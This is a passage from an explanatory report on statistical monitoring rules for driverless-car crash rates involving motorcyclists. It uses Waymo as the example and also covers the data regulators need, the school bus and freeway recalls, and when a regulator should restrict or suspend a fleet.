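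Miles already driven are much weaker evidence about a city where the fleet has not yet driven. Jang's forecast for Miami was 0.68 crashes per million miles, with an interval of 0.05 to 11.3. There is also reason to distrust the forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver, because all three are well below the lowest rate in the four existing cities, 2.9 in Phoenix.

The method would be harder to apply to motorcyclists. Eight injury crashes across all of Waymo's cities are too few to show how much motorcyclists' risk differs from city to city, so a regulator would have to choose the weight by judgement.

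### A yearly alarm for motorcyclist injuries

Waymo's vehicles had 8 injury crashes with motorcyclists in 271.3 million miles, and a regulator could use that rate as a starting point for a monitoring rule. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drives 208 million miles a year and would average about 6.1 such crashes a year if its crash rate stayed the same. The regulator could, for example, raise an alarm when a year's total reaches 11.

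- If the risk has not changed, chance alone produces 11 or more crashes in 4.8% of years.
- If the risk has doubled, the expected number is 12.3, and the total reaches 11 in 68% of years.

The rule would therefore miss about one doubling in three in its first year.

These error rates are correct only if the past record gives the fleet's true long-run average, but that record contains only eight crashes. If the true average were 12 crashes in 271.3 million miles, which is well inside the confidence interval, the alarm would go off in nearly a third of years even if the risk had not changed. To allow for chance in both periods, the regulator would have to wait for 14 crashes in a year, and a doubled risk would produce that many in only 35% of years.

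An alarm doesn't mean the system has become more dangerous than human drivers. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 33 injury crashes with motorcyclists over the same distance, so a fleet with 11 would have a third as many. But something may have changed, and it is worth finding early.

The expected number of crashes has to change with the fleet's mileage, because an unchanged system that drives twice as far would have twice as many crashes. Motorcycle traffic also rises in summer, so a fixed weekly figure would cause false alarms in July and could hide a problem in January.

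### Checking more often

Checking every quarter can catch a sudden rise sooner, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. An unchanged fleet would have four or more injury crashes with motorcyclists in 7% of quarters, so the chance of at least one false alarm over four quarters is 25%. Even the yearly rule has a 22% chance of a false alarm within five years. Watching pedestrians and cyclists too adds more chances of a false alarm for each group.

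Sequential tests correct for repeated checking. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War. It compares how probable the record would be if the risk had doubled with how probable it would be if nothing had changed. When the fleet has had *k* crashes and an unchanged system would have been expected to have μ, the ratio of those probabilities is

2^*k* × e^(−μ)

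If the risk has not changed, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the regulator looks. However, the test needs more crashes to signal a rise than a single check at the end of the year, 14 rather than 11. It can signal a rise earlier if the total reaches 7 by the end of the first quarter or 9 by the middle of the year.

This test works well for a newly approved system. If a fleet has driven safely for years, however, its good record makes the ratio so small that a new fault would take a long time to push it back up. A method called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this by keeping a running score that can't fall below zero:

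1. Add 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, for each injury crash with a motorcyclist.
2. Subtract the number of crashes expected for the miles driven, currently about 0.12 a week.
3. If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 3.0.

Five crashes in just under four weeks would set off the alarm, and so would seven in fifteen weeks. The table compares the rules, assuming that the risk doubles at the start of a period and that the running score is zero at that point.

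| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to notice a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or more crashes in a year | 21 years | 18 months |
| 4 or more in a quarter | 3.6 years | 8 months |
| 5 or more in a quarter | 12 years | 15 months |
| Running score of 3.0 | 11 years | 12 months |
| Running score of 3.6 | 22 years | 15 months |

The running score detects a doubling of risk roughly three months sooner than the yearly check, with about the same rate of false alarms. It detects larger changes much faster, and a score of 3.0 would reveal a fourfold rise after about three months.

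### Faster signals and what they cost

Pooling several companies' crashes gives larger numbers, which helps to detect a shared problem, such as a faulty sensor from one supplier, but it can hide a problem at a single company. Suppose three companies each had Waymo's mileage and motorcyclist record. Together they would expect 18 injury crashes with motorcyclists a year, and an alarm set at 26 crashes would have a false alarm rate of about 5%. If the risk doubled at all three, the alarm would catch it 97% of the time. If it doubled at only one, the pooled alarm would catch it 41% of the time, compared with 68% for an alarm on that company alone.

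Hard braking happens more often than injury crashes. California's new rules require companies to report hard braking events, system failures, immobilised vehicles and mileage. If a fleet braked hard near a motorcycle 100 times for every injury crash, it would record about 50 of these events a month, so a doubling would be obvious within a month.

The regulator would first need evidence that hard braking rises and falls with injuries. The two may not be linked, because a system that fails to recognise a motorcycle won't brake for it. An update that made the software worse at detecting motorcycles could reduce hard braking while increasing the danger. An update that made the car more cautious could increase hard braking and protect a rider ahead, but endanger one behind.

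Near misses and traffic violations can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, but the number recorded depends on who is watching. Austin's schools recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars around school buses and Atlanta's recorded six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). The difference could come from the cars, the miles driven near schools or the number of buses with cameras. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents reflects how readily people report them, how widely a system is used and how often it does harm per use.

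### The data a regulator needs

All of these rules need mileage data and reliable crash records. The table compares what a monitoring rule for motorcyclists needs with what Teoh and colleagues at IIHS recommended after working with the federal crash reports.

| Data needed | Problem in the federal reports | IIHS recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Miles by month, place and mode of operation | Companies don't have to report miles | Require them, in a standard form |
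| One record per crash | 1,692 records described only 977 crashes | One record per crash, or a label for the most complete and recent one |
| Standard injury codes | The severity categories don't match police codes | Use the police scale |
| Type of every road user hit or hurt | Researchers identified motorcyclists by reading the written accounts | Use the crash types in NHTSA's other databases |
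| Unredacted written accounts | Companies redacted part of nearly all accounts and the whole of some | Give guidance on redaction and ban complete redaction |

The recommendation on crash types would not be enough for motorcyclists. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, the study that sorted driverless crashes into NHTSA's types, had no category for motorcyclists. Each crash record therefore needs a separate field for the road-user type of every person hit or hurt.

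The researchers also want each record to show who or what was driving just before impact, and to distinguish a remote driver, who controls the car, from a remote assistant, who only advises it. This would help investigators tell a software fault from a human mistake.

Many of these gaps follow from the purpose of NHTSA's reporting order. Teoh and colleagues say the agency mainly wanted to find defects and prompt recalls, for which a single detailed report can be enough. NHTSA opened its investigation of the Santa Monica crash based on one report. Reports collected for that purpose can reveal a fault, but they can't show whether the risk to riders per mile is rising.

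### The school bus recall

Waymo's school bus fault shows how monitoring can lead to a recall before anyone is hurt. Waymo's own monitoring found that on 22 September 2025 one of its cars had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's stop arm was still out. In October, NHTSA opened an investigation after a robotaxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

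The same month, Waymo's engineers traced a rise in such events to software that sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved the car out of the way. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. When announcing the recall, it also cited a record of twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That record did not reflect the fault, which had caused no known collisions.

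Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. In late November an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it would do so (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), but the company declined.

Violations continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

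In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). NHTSA noted that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction. The rate per mile could still have fallen sharply, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and Waymo's cars drove roughly ten times as far in the following year. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March. To judge whether the correction worked, NHTSA needs the miles driven near schools in term time before and after it, and the cause of each later incident.

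### From inquiry to suspension

The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, argues that officials should judge automated vehicles by consistent data over millions of miles, not by an isolated incident or viral video (GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026)). Such data are the right way to decide whether a system is safer than human drivers. But individual incidents led to the school bus recall, and a regulator can investigate an incident without taking a fleet off the road.

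When a statistical alarm goes off, the regulator should first open an inquiry, because the alarm may be false and doesn't identify a cause. The regulator can ask for video, vehicle logs and recent software changes, and stop the fleet from growing until the company explains the rise.

If the evidence links the higher risk to particular conditions, the regulator can restrict driving in those conditions while the company works on a correction. California's new rules allow the DMV to limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. Companies also impose such limits themselves. In April 2026 Waymo narrowed its cars' operating area to avoid flooded higher-speed roads, because the cars might slow for standing water without stopping, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* (2026).

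A restriction can become stricter if the problem returns. Waymo issued a recall in June after 13 incidents in construction zones and kept its cars off highways until it could update them (Curry, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, 2026). In November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol traffic break. California then barred the company from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, until it shows it has corrected the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

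Waymo replied that the construction incident had caused no collision or injury, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. Later that month, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, both of which endanger people on foot.

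Based on Waymo's current mileage and published injury rates, suspending its whole service would lead to about 12 more injury crashes each week if people drove those miles instead. More motorcyclists would also be injured, even if the system's risk to them had doubled.

A regulator can't wait for proof that automated vehicles are more dangerous to motorcyclists than human drivers are. Over 208 million miles, the fleet would need about 46 injury crashes with motorcyclists, more than seven times the number expected now, before the lower end of the interval for its crash rate rose above the human rate. Suspending the fleet before then makes sense if a company hides information, as Cruise did, or if restrictions and corrections have repeatedly failed.

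A company can return from suspension in stages. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the state reinstated the robotaxi developer Pony.ai's permit after a crash into roadway barriers, but required a safety driver in its cars. With a safety driver, a company can gather new evidence while someone is ready to take over, although those miles can't show how the car would perform alone.
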